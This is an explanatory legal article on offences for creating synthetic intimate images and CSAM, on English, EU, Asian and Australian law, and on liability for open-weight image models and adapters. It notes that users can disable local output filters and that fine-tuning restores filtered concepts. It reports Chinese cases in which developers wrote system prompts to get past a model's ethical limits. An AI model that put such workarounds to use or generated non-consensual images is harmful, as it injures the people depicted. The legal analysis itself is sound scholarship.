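# Creation Offences for Synthetic Media and the Release of Open-Weight Generative Models

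## What are creation offences, and what is an open-weight model?

A creation offence is the crime of making a prohibited image, or in some laws of asking someone else to make it, whether or not another person sees it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Such models became relevant to creation offences after August 2022, when Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion for download and some people began using it, and later models like it, to make sexual images of real people. Two kinds of image matter here. A non-consensual intimate image (NCII) is a sexual or intimate image, real or synthetic, of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or recordings of child sexual abuse, including synthetic ones where the law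 covers them.

### Sharing, making and supplying the tool

Criminal law can target the person who shares such a picture, the person who makes it, or whoever supplies the means of making it. England and Wales now has all three kinds of offence for images of adults in one statute, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, where they are easiest to tell apart.

A man who sends a fake nude picture of a colleague to a group chat commits a distribution offence. Since January 2024, section 66B has made it a crime to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The word "appears" means the offence covers fakes. Threatening to share such an image is also a crime, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the image exists.

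If he makes the picture, saves it on his laptop and tells nobody, only a creation offence covers what he did. Parliament added one, section 66E, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and it has been in force since 6 February 2026. It applies to a "purported intimate image", meaning one that looks like a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not, or is not only, a real one. A companion offence, section 66F, applies if he instead asks a stranger on a forum to make the picture for him, even if the stranger never makes it and wherever the stranger lives.

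A tool offence applies at an earlier stage, when someone makes or supplies the means of creating an image. A programmer who sells an app for turning clothed photographs into naked ones may never make such a picture. Section 66I, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) gave apps, websites, AI models and bots as examples, and said the offence targets those who design and supply the tools, not those who use them.

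The law on CSAM developed in a different order. Making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal in the United Kingdom under a 1978 statute, but the Home Office acknowledged in a May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the models offenders had tuned to produce it were not illegal. Section 72 of the Act fills that gap with a separate tool offence, which was not yet in force in August 2026. Unlike section 66I, it covers merely possessing such a model.

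Other countries criminalise different acts. In a briefing paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, Bailie (2026) found that a range of jurisdictions punish distributing sexual deepfakes of adults, while a smaller but growing number punish creating them. In South Korea, creating one carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. United States federal law covers publishing and threatening to publish, though Texas and Florida have their own offences of producing or generating the image. Under Australian federal law, having made the image only aggravates the offence of transmitting it, raising the maximum sentence from six years to seven. In the United States and Australia, whether it is a crime to make an image and keep it private may therefore depend on the state.

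### What a person downloads

Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a very large set of captioned pictures, add random noise to each, and have a neural network estimate the noise. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error in the estimate, and repeats this many millions of times. In symbols, the program adjusts these numbers, θ, to make ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² small on average, where ε is the true noise, ε_θ the network's estimate, x_t the picture at noise level t, and c the caption.

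Those numbers θ are the weights, or parameters. One early version of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million of them, and FLUX.1-dev, a later model from the company Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion. At two bytes each, the FLUX.1-dev weights make a file of about 24 gigabytes. The training pictures shaped every number in the file, but the file is not a collection of those pictures. To produce a new image, software starts from pure noise and uses the weights to remove a little of it at a time, guided by the user's written request (the prompt), until a picture remains.

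The practical effects depend heavily on who runs that last process. With a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's computers. The user sends a prompt and receives an image, so the developer can refuse the prompt, check the image, close the account or quickly change the model. With an open-weight model, the user has a copy of the weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) notes that the user can run and modify the model on a local device without the developer's oversight. Nobody else need receive a log of the prompt, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

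In 2022, OpenAI offered its DALL-E 2 generator only through a hosted service. It removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the output and suspended suspicious users. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, report that researchers later got some explicit images past these measures, but know of no evidence that anyone used the service at scale to make NCII of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download four months later, with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images that users could easily disable. Its derivatives became effective tools for making NCII. Access may not explain the whole difference, since the models' training data also differed.

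"Open-weight" describes how a model is released, and people can still use such a model through a hosted service. Many of the "nudify" websites that ask a customer only for a photograph and a payment are hosted services that their operators built on someone else's downloadable model.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

The base model is the general-purpose model that a developer first releases. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does well. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a user who wants better pictures of livestock trains the model further on photographs of cows.

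Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so most hobbyists train an adapter instead, usually by a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay frozen. Training produces a separate set of changes, Δ, and when the user loads both files, the software computes with θ + Δ. LoRA saves memory by restricting the form of Δ. If a layer's weights fill a table of 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, the full set of changes to that layer contains nine million numbers. LoRA might learn two thin tables, one of 3,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 3,000, and multiply them to get the full set. The two tables contain 96,000 numbers, about one per cent as many.

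An adapter is a small file that people can easily swap, and it does nothing without its base model. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability does not belong to an adapter in isolation, because the harm an adapter can do depends on how people use it, and users can combine adapters or merge whole models. This complicates any law that refers to "a thing" made for a purpose.

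An adapter can reproduce a style, an object or a person. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people on one site, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. They also found makers of such adapters who said they had needed as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. A derivative model is any fine-tuned, merged or adapted version of a base model, including an adapter. A model host is a site that stores such files and offers them for download; the best known for images are Civitai and Hugging Face.

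### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure intended to stop prohibited output. It can be built into the training data, the weights or the software around the model.

Some developers remove sexual images, or images of children, from the training data, hoping that the model will then be bad at generating them. Filtering reduces unsafe output but does not eliminate it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers trained generators on data with different shares of unsafe images. About 26 per cent of test prompts produced unsafe output when 9.6 per cent of the training images were unsafe, and about 16 per cent still did when a classifier had filtered out all the images it identified as unsafe. Three other classifiers flagged between 1 and 13 per cent of the images that the first had passed, so unsafe images it missed may explain some of the remaining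 unsafe output.

A developer can change a finished model's weights by training it further so that it loses a particular ability, which is called concept unlearning. The effects of unlearning and of filtering the training data both remain when the model file is copied, but neither is necessarily permanent. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can restore a concept even after perfect filtering.

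The surrounding software includes filters that reject certain prompts, classifiers that inspect each finished picture, and account checks. These can work quite well on a hosted service, where the operator controls them, but on a home computer the user can choose not to run them, because they are separate from the weights. A licence that forbids sexual images of real people is weaker still, since it is a promise and does not change what the model can generate.

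### Some ideas from criminal law

A crime normally has two parts: what the accused did, which lawyers call the conduct, and what was in the accused's mind. Under section 66E the conduct is creating the image, and under section 66I it is making, adapting, supplying or offering the generator.

The same conduct can be a different crime depending on the accused's state of mind. Somebody who intentionally shares an intimate picture without consent or a reasonable belief in consent faces less than a year in prison under section 66B. If the prosecution also proves an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, the maximum is two years. Intention in this sense means that the accused aimed at the result. Knowledge means awareness, and a person can know that something will probably happen without wanting it. Recklessness means, roughly, seeing a risk and unreasonably running it. Negligence requires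 no awareness, only a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. German law, for example, punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so.

Some rules apply an objective standard rather than relying on the accused's state of mind. Under section 66I, whether somebody made or supplied a program for the purpose of generating such images depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from all the circumstances. A developer who sincerely believes the product is an art tool could still be found to have made it for that purpose.

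The principal is the person who commits the offence, and an accessory is someone who helps or encourages them. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study in which two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors took part, describes the equivalent German rules. A perpetrator acts personally, through another person used as an instrument, or jointly with others, while a participant instigates or assists. The study treats the user who generates CSAM as generally the main offender, and those responsible for the model as possible assistants. Under German law, only human beings can commit crimes. In England a company can also be guilty, and a director who consents to or connives at a company's section 66I offence is guilty too.

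The prosecution usually has to prove everything, but some statutes provide a defence that the accused must prove. In England, this means showing that the defence is more likely than not to be true. Someone who creates a purported intimate image can try to prove a reasonable excuse, and someone who supplies a generator can try to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who have not consented. When there is little evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, so for a small developer with few records, the burden may matter more than the definition of the crime.

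### Four people and one picture

Suppose that a company, A, releases a base model. A hobbyist, B, trains an adapter for it on photographs of a real woman, and a model host, C, lists the adapter. A user, D, then uses the adapter at home to generate an intimate image of the woman. Everyone involved is an adult, and they may live in different countries.

| | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
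| **A, developer** | Filtered most sexual images out of the training data, published the weights with an output filter, and wrote a licence that bans sexual images of real people. | That users can switch the filter off, and that people have misused earlier open-weight models in this way. A has never heard of B, D or the woman. |
| **B, adapter maker** | Took 25 ordinary, clothed photographs from the woman's public social media page, trained an adapter on A's model, and uploaded it under her name with no mention of sex. | That she had not agreed, and that some people who download such adapters make sexual images with them. B had no particular user in mind. |
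| **C, host** | Stored the adapter and listed it automatically in search results. C's rules forbid sexual depictions of real people. | That other uploaders have broken those rules. No member of staff has looked at this adapter, and nobody has complained about it. |
| **D, user** | Downloaded A's model and B's adapter, ran them without the filter, and asked for an intimate image of the woman. | Exactly what the image would show, and that she had not consented. |

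D keeps the picture on the computer and shows it to nobody. The woman does not know that it exists.

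## Why did lawmakers move from punishing sharing to punishing making?

D, the user at home who generated an intimate image of a woman and showed it to nobody, would have committed no intimate-image offence in England and Wales before 6 February 2026. Less than four years earlier, the government's adviser on law reform had recommended against making this an offence.

### The 2022 advice against a making offence

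The Law Commission, the independent statutory body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, concluded a three-year review with *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). At the time, the law did not fully cover even sharing, because the main offence of disclosing a private sexual photograph excluded pictures that someone had altered to make them sexual. To close this gap, the Commission recommended making it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, or threaten to, whether the picture came from a camera or from software, but it did not recommend an offence of making one.

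Consultees had told the Commission that making fake intimate images might be common and could cause harms like those of other image abuse. The Commission's summary mentions a website for virtually undressing women that had 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. But on the evidence the Commission had heard, most of the harm came from sharing the images or threatening to share them.

*Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) explains why the Commission did not recommend an offence of making sexual deepfakes. The Commission accepted that making one violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but thought that a woman who never learns of it suffers little or no harm. It saw secretly photographing her as different, because that intrudes on her privacy more tangibly even if she never finds out. Given so little harm, it thought a making offence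 would interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression.

Allen, a legal commentator, thought it inconsistent for the Commission to leave making unpunished. The same report recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases, which suggests that the act itself is the wrong. The objection is good but not decisive, because a legislature can judge a whole class of conduct harmful enough to punish and then not require proof of harm in each case. The Commission's view was that making, as a class, was not harmful enough. However, its reasoning depends heavily on the victim not knowing about the image, and that can change whenever someone finds the file.

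### From motive to consent

In November 2022 ministers promised to implement the Law Commission's recommendations, according to the project page for *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*. Parliament enacted the sharing offences the following year. By April 2024 the government had changed its mind about punishing making, and proposed an offence of creating a sexually explicit deepfake. The prosecution would have to prove that the creator intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification.

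McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, objected that motive is hard to prove and makes no difference to the harm. A defendant could claim to have been joking, and the nudify app ClothOff already advertised itself as humour. The Law Commission had made a similar complaint about the older offences of taking and sharing real images, saying that someone could admit the act and still escape prosecution because nobody could prove why they had done it.

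The government's first amendment, in early 2025, still included the two motives (UK Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). Baroness Owen, a member of the House of Lords, had meanwhile introduced her own bill, and McGlynn (2024) wrote a briefing for it, *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. When the government's bill became law on 19 June 2025, it no longer included either motive, it used "intimate" instead of "sexual", and it made requesting an image a separate offence. Ministers did not bring the offences into force until February 2026. The law firm Wiggin, in *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, attributes the timing to the controversy over sexualised pictures made with X's chatbot Grok.

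### What sections 66E and 66F require

Under section 66E, the prosecution must prove that the accused intentionally created a purported intimate image of another person, that the person did not consent, and that the accused did not reasonably believe that they did. The court judges whether a belief was reasonable by considering all the circumstances, including anything the accused did to find out whether the person consented. The accused's motive is irrelevant to guilt. Consent can be general, so a performer could agree in advance to a category of images.

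The image must look like a photograph or film, which excludes written stories and obvious drawings. Retouching a genuine nude photograph does not count as creation if the result shows no additional intimate detail and no additional person. Stored data counts as an image if it can be converted into one, so a defendant could not escape liability by saving the file and never opening it.

Section 66F covers more than its short title suggests. A request can be general or specific, and can be made to one person or to the readers of a public forum. Accepting a seller's offer can also count as a request. It is also an offence to ask that an image, if anyone makes it, include or leave out some detail. The consent that matters is consent to the request rather than to the image.

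Only magistrates' courts try these offences. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term rises to 51 weeks for offences committed after a provision of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* takes effect. Because private images can take a long time to surface, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives prosecutors up to three years from the offence, provided they bring the case within six months of having enough evidence. A court can confiscate the image and whatever contains it. The explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* gives a phone, a laptop and a hard drive as examples, so a user who ran a model at home could lose the computer as well as the image.

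The accused can still prove a reasonable excuse, but the Act does not list what qualifies. For the offence it proposed of taking or sharing, the Law Commission had suggested a list that included criminal investigation, genuine scientific or educational purposes and the public interest. Ministers must review how the defence works and publish the result within two years of commencement.

### The older rule for images of children

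English law had punished making CSAM for decades under the *Protection of Children Act 1978*. Possessing it is a separate offence under the *Criminal Justice Act 1988*. Consent is not a defence to either offence. Section 66E, by contrast, protects a particular person against a use of their likeness, so it does not apply to an image of an adult who does not exist.

European Union law draws a similar line. Fedorczyk, in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, reads the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse as covering realistic images even where no real child was involved. In some countries, however, the traditional definition of child sexual abuse material presupposes a real child. Peralta Gutiérrez (2026), in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*, a draft for a Council of Europe working group, gives the example of a Danish investigation into a producer who sold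 AI-generated material by subscription. The case raised the question of whether the traditional definition covered wholly artificial children.

### Other countries have gone less far, or further

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes by 14 June 2027. Article 5(1)(b) covers "producing, manipulating or altering and subsequently making accessible to the public", and recital 19 confirms that the offence does not cover production without publication. The conduct must also be likely to cause serious harm.

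That wording has two further gaps. Fedorczyk points out that, on a literal reading, a person who republishes somebody else's deepfake commits no offence, because only the maker can "subsequently" publish it. The image must also make the person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities. McGlynn and Toparlak note that this would exclude the plain nude pictures that nudify apps mostly produce. These are minimum rules, however, and member states may go further.

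Article 254ba of the Dutch criminal code punishes unlawfully making a sexual image of another person, and also possessing one if the holder knows or should suspect that it was made unlawfully. The legislature did not write the article with deepfakes in mind. The Amsterdam District Court first applied it to a deepfake in November 2023, when the article had a different number, and sentenced the maker to 180 hours of community service. The defendant had also distributed the video, so the case did not test private making on its own.

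France's 2024 offence applies once the maker shows the image to even one other person. Italy's, from October 2025, requires dissemination, unjust harm and an image that could mislead people about its authenticity. Germany was still planning an offence covering both production and distribution after the Italian law had passed.

South Korea used to punish making a sexual deepfake only if the maker meant to distribute it, but its 2024 amendments removed that condition. Peralta Gutiérrez lists editing, possession and dissemination as the conduct now covered. Australia's federal offence, also from 2024, covers transmission over the internet or a phone network. Transmission includes advertising an image, and a sender who gave no thought to consent counts as reckless. The state of Victoria went further in 2022 by making it an offence to produce an intimate image. The statute's example is digitally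 placing someone's face on a naked body from an online magazine.

In the table, "no" means that the named provision does not cover the conduct. Another law in the same country may.

| Law | Making | Requesting | Possessing | Sharing | Supplying tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **England and Wales, adults** (sections 66B, 66E, 66F and 66I) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **England and Wales, CSAM** (1978 and 1988 Acts; section 72 of the 2026 Act) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in force in August 2026 |
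| **EU minimum** (Directive 2024/1385) | Only if the maker then publishes | No | No | To the public, if serious harm is likely | No |
| **Netherlands** (Article 254ba) | Yes, up to one year | No | Yes, up to one year | Publishing, up to two years | No |
| **France** (Article 226-8-1) | No | No | No | Yes, even to one person | No |
| **Italy** (Article 612-quater) | No | No | No | If it causes unjust harm and could deceive | No |
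| **South Korea** (2024 amendments) | Yes, up to seven years | No | Yes, up to three years | Yes | No |
| **Australia, federal** (sections 474.17A and 474.17AA) | Only aggravates transmission | No | No | Yes, up to six years | No |
| **Victoria** (2022 amendments) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

D's conduct would therefore be a crime in London, Amsterdam, Seoul and Melbourne, but the French and Italian provisions would not cover it. Penalties also vary widely. South Korea's maximum for making an image is fourteen times England's current maximum.

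### The case for punishing private making

Voyeurism is the closest precedent. Most legal systems punish a man who secretly films a woman undressing, even if he shows nobody the film and she never learns of it. McGlynn and Toparlak (2025), in *The 'new voyeurism'*, argue that generating a sexual image of a woman is a modern version of the same wrong. In both cases, he decides to see her sexually without her agreement. The comparison is not exact, since a hidden camera records her actual body and a generator invents one. But it does show that conduct can be criminal even if the victim is unaware of it.

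Their earlier opinion also describes what happens when women do find out. One victim said that the once treasured photographs used to make a deepfake now felt like a picture of an assault. Such testimony shows that discovery hurts even if the image is never shared, but it cannot show that an undiscovered image hurts anybody. The argument for punishing the making of undiscovered images therefore has to rest on autonomy, or on the risk that the file will leak through carelessness, hacking or a later quarrel.

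The risk argument may justify punishing possession as well as creation. If the danger lies in the stored file, it is the same when a person keeps an image that someone else made, and the Dutch and South Korean laws cover that person too. The Law Commission rejected a possession offence for images of adults because people could commit it by forgetting where they had stored something. Sections 66E and 66F do not cover possession either. As Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) explains, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* moved slightly towards criminalising possession, with an offence of screenshotting an intimate image that the sender had made available only for a limited time.

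Evidence of deterrence is thin. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a 2017 American survey in which most respondents who admitted to image-based abuse said criminal penalties would have been most likely to stop them. But people are poor judges of what would have changed their own behaviour, and few respondents could have been thinking of image generators. Stronger evidence came after the British government announced its plan in April 2024, when the largest deepfake pornography website and a nudify app blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. Their operators had businesses to protect and acted when the law was only a proposal. That kind of pressure works on a hosted service, but a person who already has the weights on a laptop does not need the service.

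The argument from proof is stronger. Once the image is in evidence, prosecutors relying on a consent-based offence do not have to prove why the maker wanted it. This would make a considerable difference in D's case, because D told nobody and left no messages that might reveal an intention to humiliate.

### The objections and their replies

In *Addressing Deepfake Porn Doesn't Require New Criminal Laws*, Karaian, a criminologist at Carleton University in Canada, defends private fantasy. Karaian cites a survey of 1,516 adults in which 51.7 per cent of women and 61.9 per cent of men had fantasised about sex with a celebrity. Nobody needs permission to imagine another person, and Karaian argues that making an image can be a way of exploring the same fantasy. Where an image causes real distress, Karaian would rely on removal orders and civil claims for invasion of privacy, and doubts that more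 criminal law would reduce sexual violence.

McGlynn and Toparlak reply that a digital file, unlike a thought, can be copied and sent, and that a man's interest in a fantasy should not outweigh a woman's interest in her own sexual identity. The English offence is also narrower than this exchange implies. A person may still think, write or draw whatever they like about a neighbour, and commits the offence only by producing something that looks like a photograph or film. Karaian's civil remedies would be of limited use for D, because a woman who does not know about an image cannot sue over it. She cannot report it to the police either, though they may find it while investigating something else.

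Freedom of expression is a harder objection to answer. McGlynn and Toparlak would allow no defence of artistic creation because, they argue, art made from someone's sexual likeness without consent still violates that person. They add that the threat of deepfakes drives women out of public discussion, so there are speech interests on both sides. Parliament was less strict and left satirists and artists the defence of reasonable excuse, but they have to prove it, and nobody yet knows how generously magistrates will apply it.

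A ban on making private pictures also raises a fear of intrusion, since the evidence will usually be on somebody's phone or computer. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that the police will get involved only when an image has come to light, perhaps because the maker told the victim or because of a hack. This eases the privacy concern but makes it harder to claim that the offence reaches conduct the sharing laws miss, because a sharing offence may already apply if the maker sends the picture to the victim. The new offence adds most where a partner finds the file, or where officers find it while searching a device for another reason, and such cases may be few.

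A related objection is that private making is hard to detect, especially with open-weight models, because a home user need leave no record with anyone else. Supporters reply that many offences are hard to enforce and that a law can express condemnation even when prosecutions are rare. Fedorczyk gives considerable weight to expressing condemnation. That is a respectable reason for having an offence, but a poor basis for expecting much less private making. Durham University's *Deepfake porn* (2024) argues for criminalising creation but concedes that criminal justice is not the only, or even the primary, solution to sexual violence.

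In Almendralejo, Spain, minors used an app reached through Telegram to make fake nudes from girls' social media photographs, and the images circulated in messaging groups. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that the case ended in convictions. Opponents worry that creation offences will turn many more adolescents into sex offenders. Supporters reply that most jurisdictions have guidance steering prosecutors away from charging young people and towards warnings and education, though this safeguard relies on official discretion.

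In England, the objection about prosecuting teenagers applies mainly to the 1978 Act rather than to the new offence in section 66E, which covers only images that appear to show an adult. A fifteen-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate will usually fall under the 1978 Act, which already punished making such images and carries heavier sentences. The new offence does expose that pupil to prosecution for making a similar image of a teacher.

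The case for a creation offence is strongest on principle and on proof at trial, and weakest on detection, so it is unsurprising that legislators have begun to look at the people who supply the tools as well as the individual maker.

### Private making and the models behind it

A person can be an accessory only if there is a principal offence to assist. While English law punished only sharing, using A's base model and B's adapter to make a picture was not in itself a crime, so neither supplier could be an accessory to it. Supplying the files might have helped D share the picture later, but that link was remote, and if D kept the picture private, there was no sharing to assist.

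Under section 66E, the crime occurs when the image is generated, so a person can now commit it using a model on a disconnected laptop, with no account, upload or audience. Parliament evidently expected that some people would commit the offence by helping others create images. The confiscation rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* apply to those who aid, abet, counsel or procure the creation of an image. The Act also exempts people who encourage or assist a mere request under section 66F from two of the general offences of encouraging or assisting crime, but contains no equivalent exemption for section 66E.

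This does not make A, B or C guilty. Supplying something that a stranger later misuses is not enough for accessory liability, which also depends on what the supplier knew and intended, and A has never heard of D. But in England, a single private use can now raise the question of accessory liability. Under the French provision, the model and adapter would not assist any offence until D showed somebody the picture.

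## Who counts as the maker of a generated image?

A court must identify who created an image before it can decide who helped. The user who writes the prompt, the person who fine-tuned the model, the service that runs it and the company that trained the base model may all have contributed. The closest English guidance comes from appeals about indecent images of children, decided around 2000, long before text-to-image models existed.

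### Causing a picture to exist

A computer repairer found indecent pictures of boys on the hard drive of Jonathan Bowden, a schoolteacher who had downloaded them from the internet for his own use. The prosecution charged him with making indecent photographs under the 1978 Act, though it accepted that he had distributed nothing and that the pictures already existed in identical form. Bowden argued that he had only possessed them. In *R v Jonathan Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal gave "make" its dictionary meaning, "to cause to exist; to produce by action, to bring about". Because downloading or printing a picture made a new copy of it, the court upheld the convictions, but it quashed the prison sentences.

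In *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that calling up an indecent picture of a child on a screen counts as "making" it, however briefly it stays there. Jayson had viewed pictures in a web browser, which automatically stored temporary copies on his computer, but he had not saved them himself. Smith had opened an email attachment from a stranger who knew what kind of picture Smith was looking for. The court dismissed both appeals. The act must be deliberate, and the accused must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent picture of a child. Someone who opens an unexpected attachment without knowing what it contains is therefore not guilty. Unintentional copying is not "making" either, as the High Court had decided in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), where the defendant did not know that his browser stored copies.

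This reasoning fits prompting even better than it fits downloading. Jayson's trial judge described him as converting electronic information, which for Jayson was not yet a picture, into an image on his screen. Software does nearly all the work in both cases, but a generated picture exists nowhere until the user asks for it, whereas Jayson's pictures already existed on somebody else's server.

Knowledge is less straightforward. Jayson clicked on thumbnails, so he knew exactly which pictures would appear, but a person who prompts a generator sees the picture only after making it. The words "likely to be" cover most of these cases, because somebody who asks for an unlawful image knows what will probably appear. They also protect a user whose innocent prompt produces an unlawful image, though that user has a much weaker excuse for running the same prompt again.

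Section 66E uses the word "creates", which the courts may read more narrowly than "makes". If downloading an existing deepfake of an adult counted as creating it, the section would punish nearly everyone who possesses one, even though Parliament left possession out. Smith's lawyer complained of the same overlap between making and possessing in the law on images of children, but there Parliament had made both a crime. D is a creator on either reading, because the picture did not exist before, D chose the woman and the content, and nobody else took part in generating it.

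### When somebody else's computer does the work

Suppose D had instead uploaded the woman's photograph to a nudify website, and the operator's servers had produced the file. Producing the file fits the dictionary meaning of making, and nothing in the definition limits making to one person.

Fault would be harder to prove. When a general-purpose service automatically answers millions of varied prompts, nobody at the company knows what a particular picture will show. The company is in much the same position as the man in *Atkins* who did not know about his browser's copies. A nudify operator knows what nearly every output will show, because that is the product, and usually has no reason to think that the people in the photographs have agreed. A prosecutor who could not prove the general-purpose company's knowledge could not argue instead that it permitted its users to make the images, because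 the 1978 Act punishes permitting someone to take a photograph but not permitting someone to make one.

Section 66F complicates the question for images of adults. It punishes asking for an image, which implies that the requester and the creator may be different people. D has made a request if the website's operator is the creator, but D is the creator if the website is only D's tool. D faces the same maximum sentence either way, but the operator is a principal in the first case and at most an accessory in the second.

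### Chinese courts and the idea of control

Chinese courts have treated people who built and ran such services as makers in their own right, and convicted them. The better-known case concerns Alien Chat, an app for intimate conversations with AI characters. The app produced text rather than pictures, but the dispute was about the same word. Its developers launched it in June 2023 on top of an overseas language model and wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) article *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports that the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan in fees. Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly selected paying users and classed 3,618 of them, involving 141 of the users, as obscene.

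In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. It found that they had written and revised the system prompt to get past the model's ethical limits. One defendant's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, set out the defence in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). Zhou said that his client had wanted a more intelligent and emotionally satisfying companion, and that overseas models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway. He also said that the chats were private and that users had steered them. The prosecution had a good answer to the claim about his client's aim, since the prompt told the model to expect explicit sexual content.

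Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, made the more basic argument that the developers had only provided a tool and had at most helped users. Yan thought it questionable to punish helpers when nobody had charged the users. The users had not committed this offence, because chatting for private amusement is not producing obscene material for profit. If a helper can be liable only when there is a principal, the court could hold the developers liable only by treating them as principals.

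Officials disagreed throughout the case about which offence applied. 刘 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* that police detained one defendant for producing obscene material, prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating it, and the indictment then alleged only disseminating. The trial court convicted him of producing. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating, but left both sentences unchanged.

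Much of the appeal concerned causation. According to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report, the defence asked for an experiment on how the system prompt affected the output, and an expert the court had found gave evidence about the technology. Comparing the model's replies with and without the prompt would have been useful. If the model wrote nearly as much obscene text without it, the prompt would look less like the cause, although the developers would still have built and sold the service.

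A second prosecution, in Yuyao, did involve pictures. Six people overrode the restrictions in an existing model and charged users for sexual chats and images. Their service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones. When the authorities examined a random sample of 12,500 stills, over 9,000 were obscene, as were over 5,000 of the moving images. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework that the defendants had built, that the defendants had real control over the output, and that their conduct had directly caused it. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) reports sentences of between three years and one month and three years and ten months. Nobody appealed.

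The judge in Yuyao defined making as expressing an idea in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. This is closer to authorship than the English test of causing a file to exist. Under this definition, the maker is most naturally whoever designed the service, though a user who invents a detailed scene has also conceived something. The argument about a framework is too broad on its own, because every user of every program works within limits that its developer set. It is persuasive in Yuyao because the defendants had turned a general tool into one that mostly produced obscene pictures. It is less persuasive for Alien Chat, where about 29 per cent of the sampled chats were obscene.

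This kind of control belongs to whoever runs the model when it generates the image. Because A has no such control over a copy on D's computer, even the Chinese reasoning, which favours prosecutors, gives little support for calling A a maker.

### A model file is not a picture

A's training run produced a base model, and B's produced an adapter. Neither produced an intimate picture of the woman. A prosecutor might try to get round this by relying on a statutory definition. Under the 1978 Act, an indecent pseudo-photograph, meaning an image that looks like a photograph, includes stored data that can be converted into one, and section 66E has a similar rule. A model is stored data, and software can turn it into a picture when given a prompt.

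In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal discussed in *Bowden*, an English court applied that definition to a disc holding data from which a computer could exactly reproduce a particular photograph. A model's weights, by contrast, do not correspond to any particular picture, and the output depends on the prompt and on random noise. If weights counted as every image they could generate, anyone with a capable image model on a laptop might possess CSAM without asking for any. Parliament would also have had little need to write a separate offence for models tuned to produce it. The argument is therefore weak. Unless a tool offence applies, A and B can be guilty only for helping or encouraging someone else.

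### A German study of who is responsible

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined when German law would treat a model's publisher as such a helper. The crime in their scenarios is generating CSAM, and they chose German law partly because it punishes generating, possessing and distributing such material.

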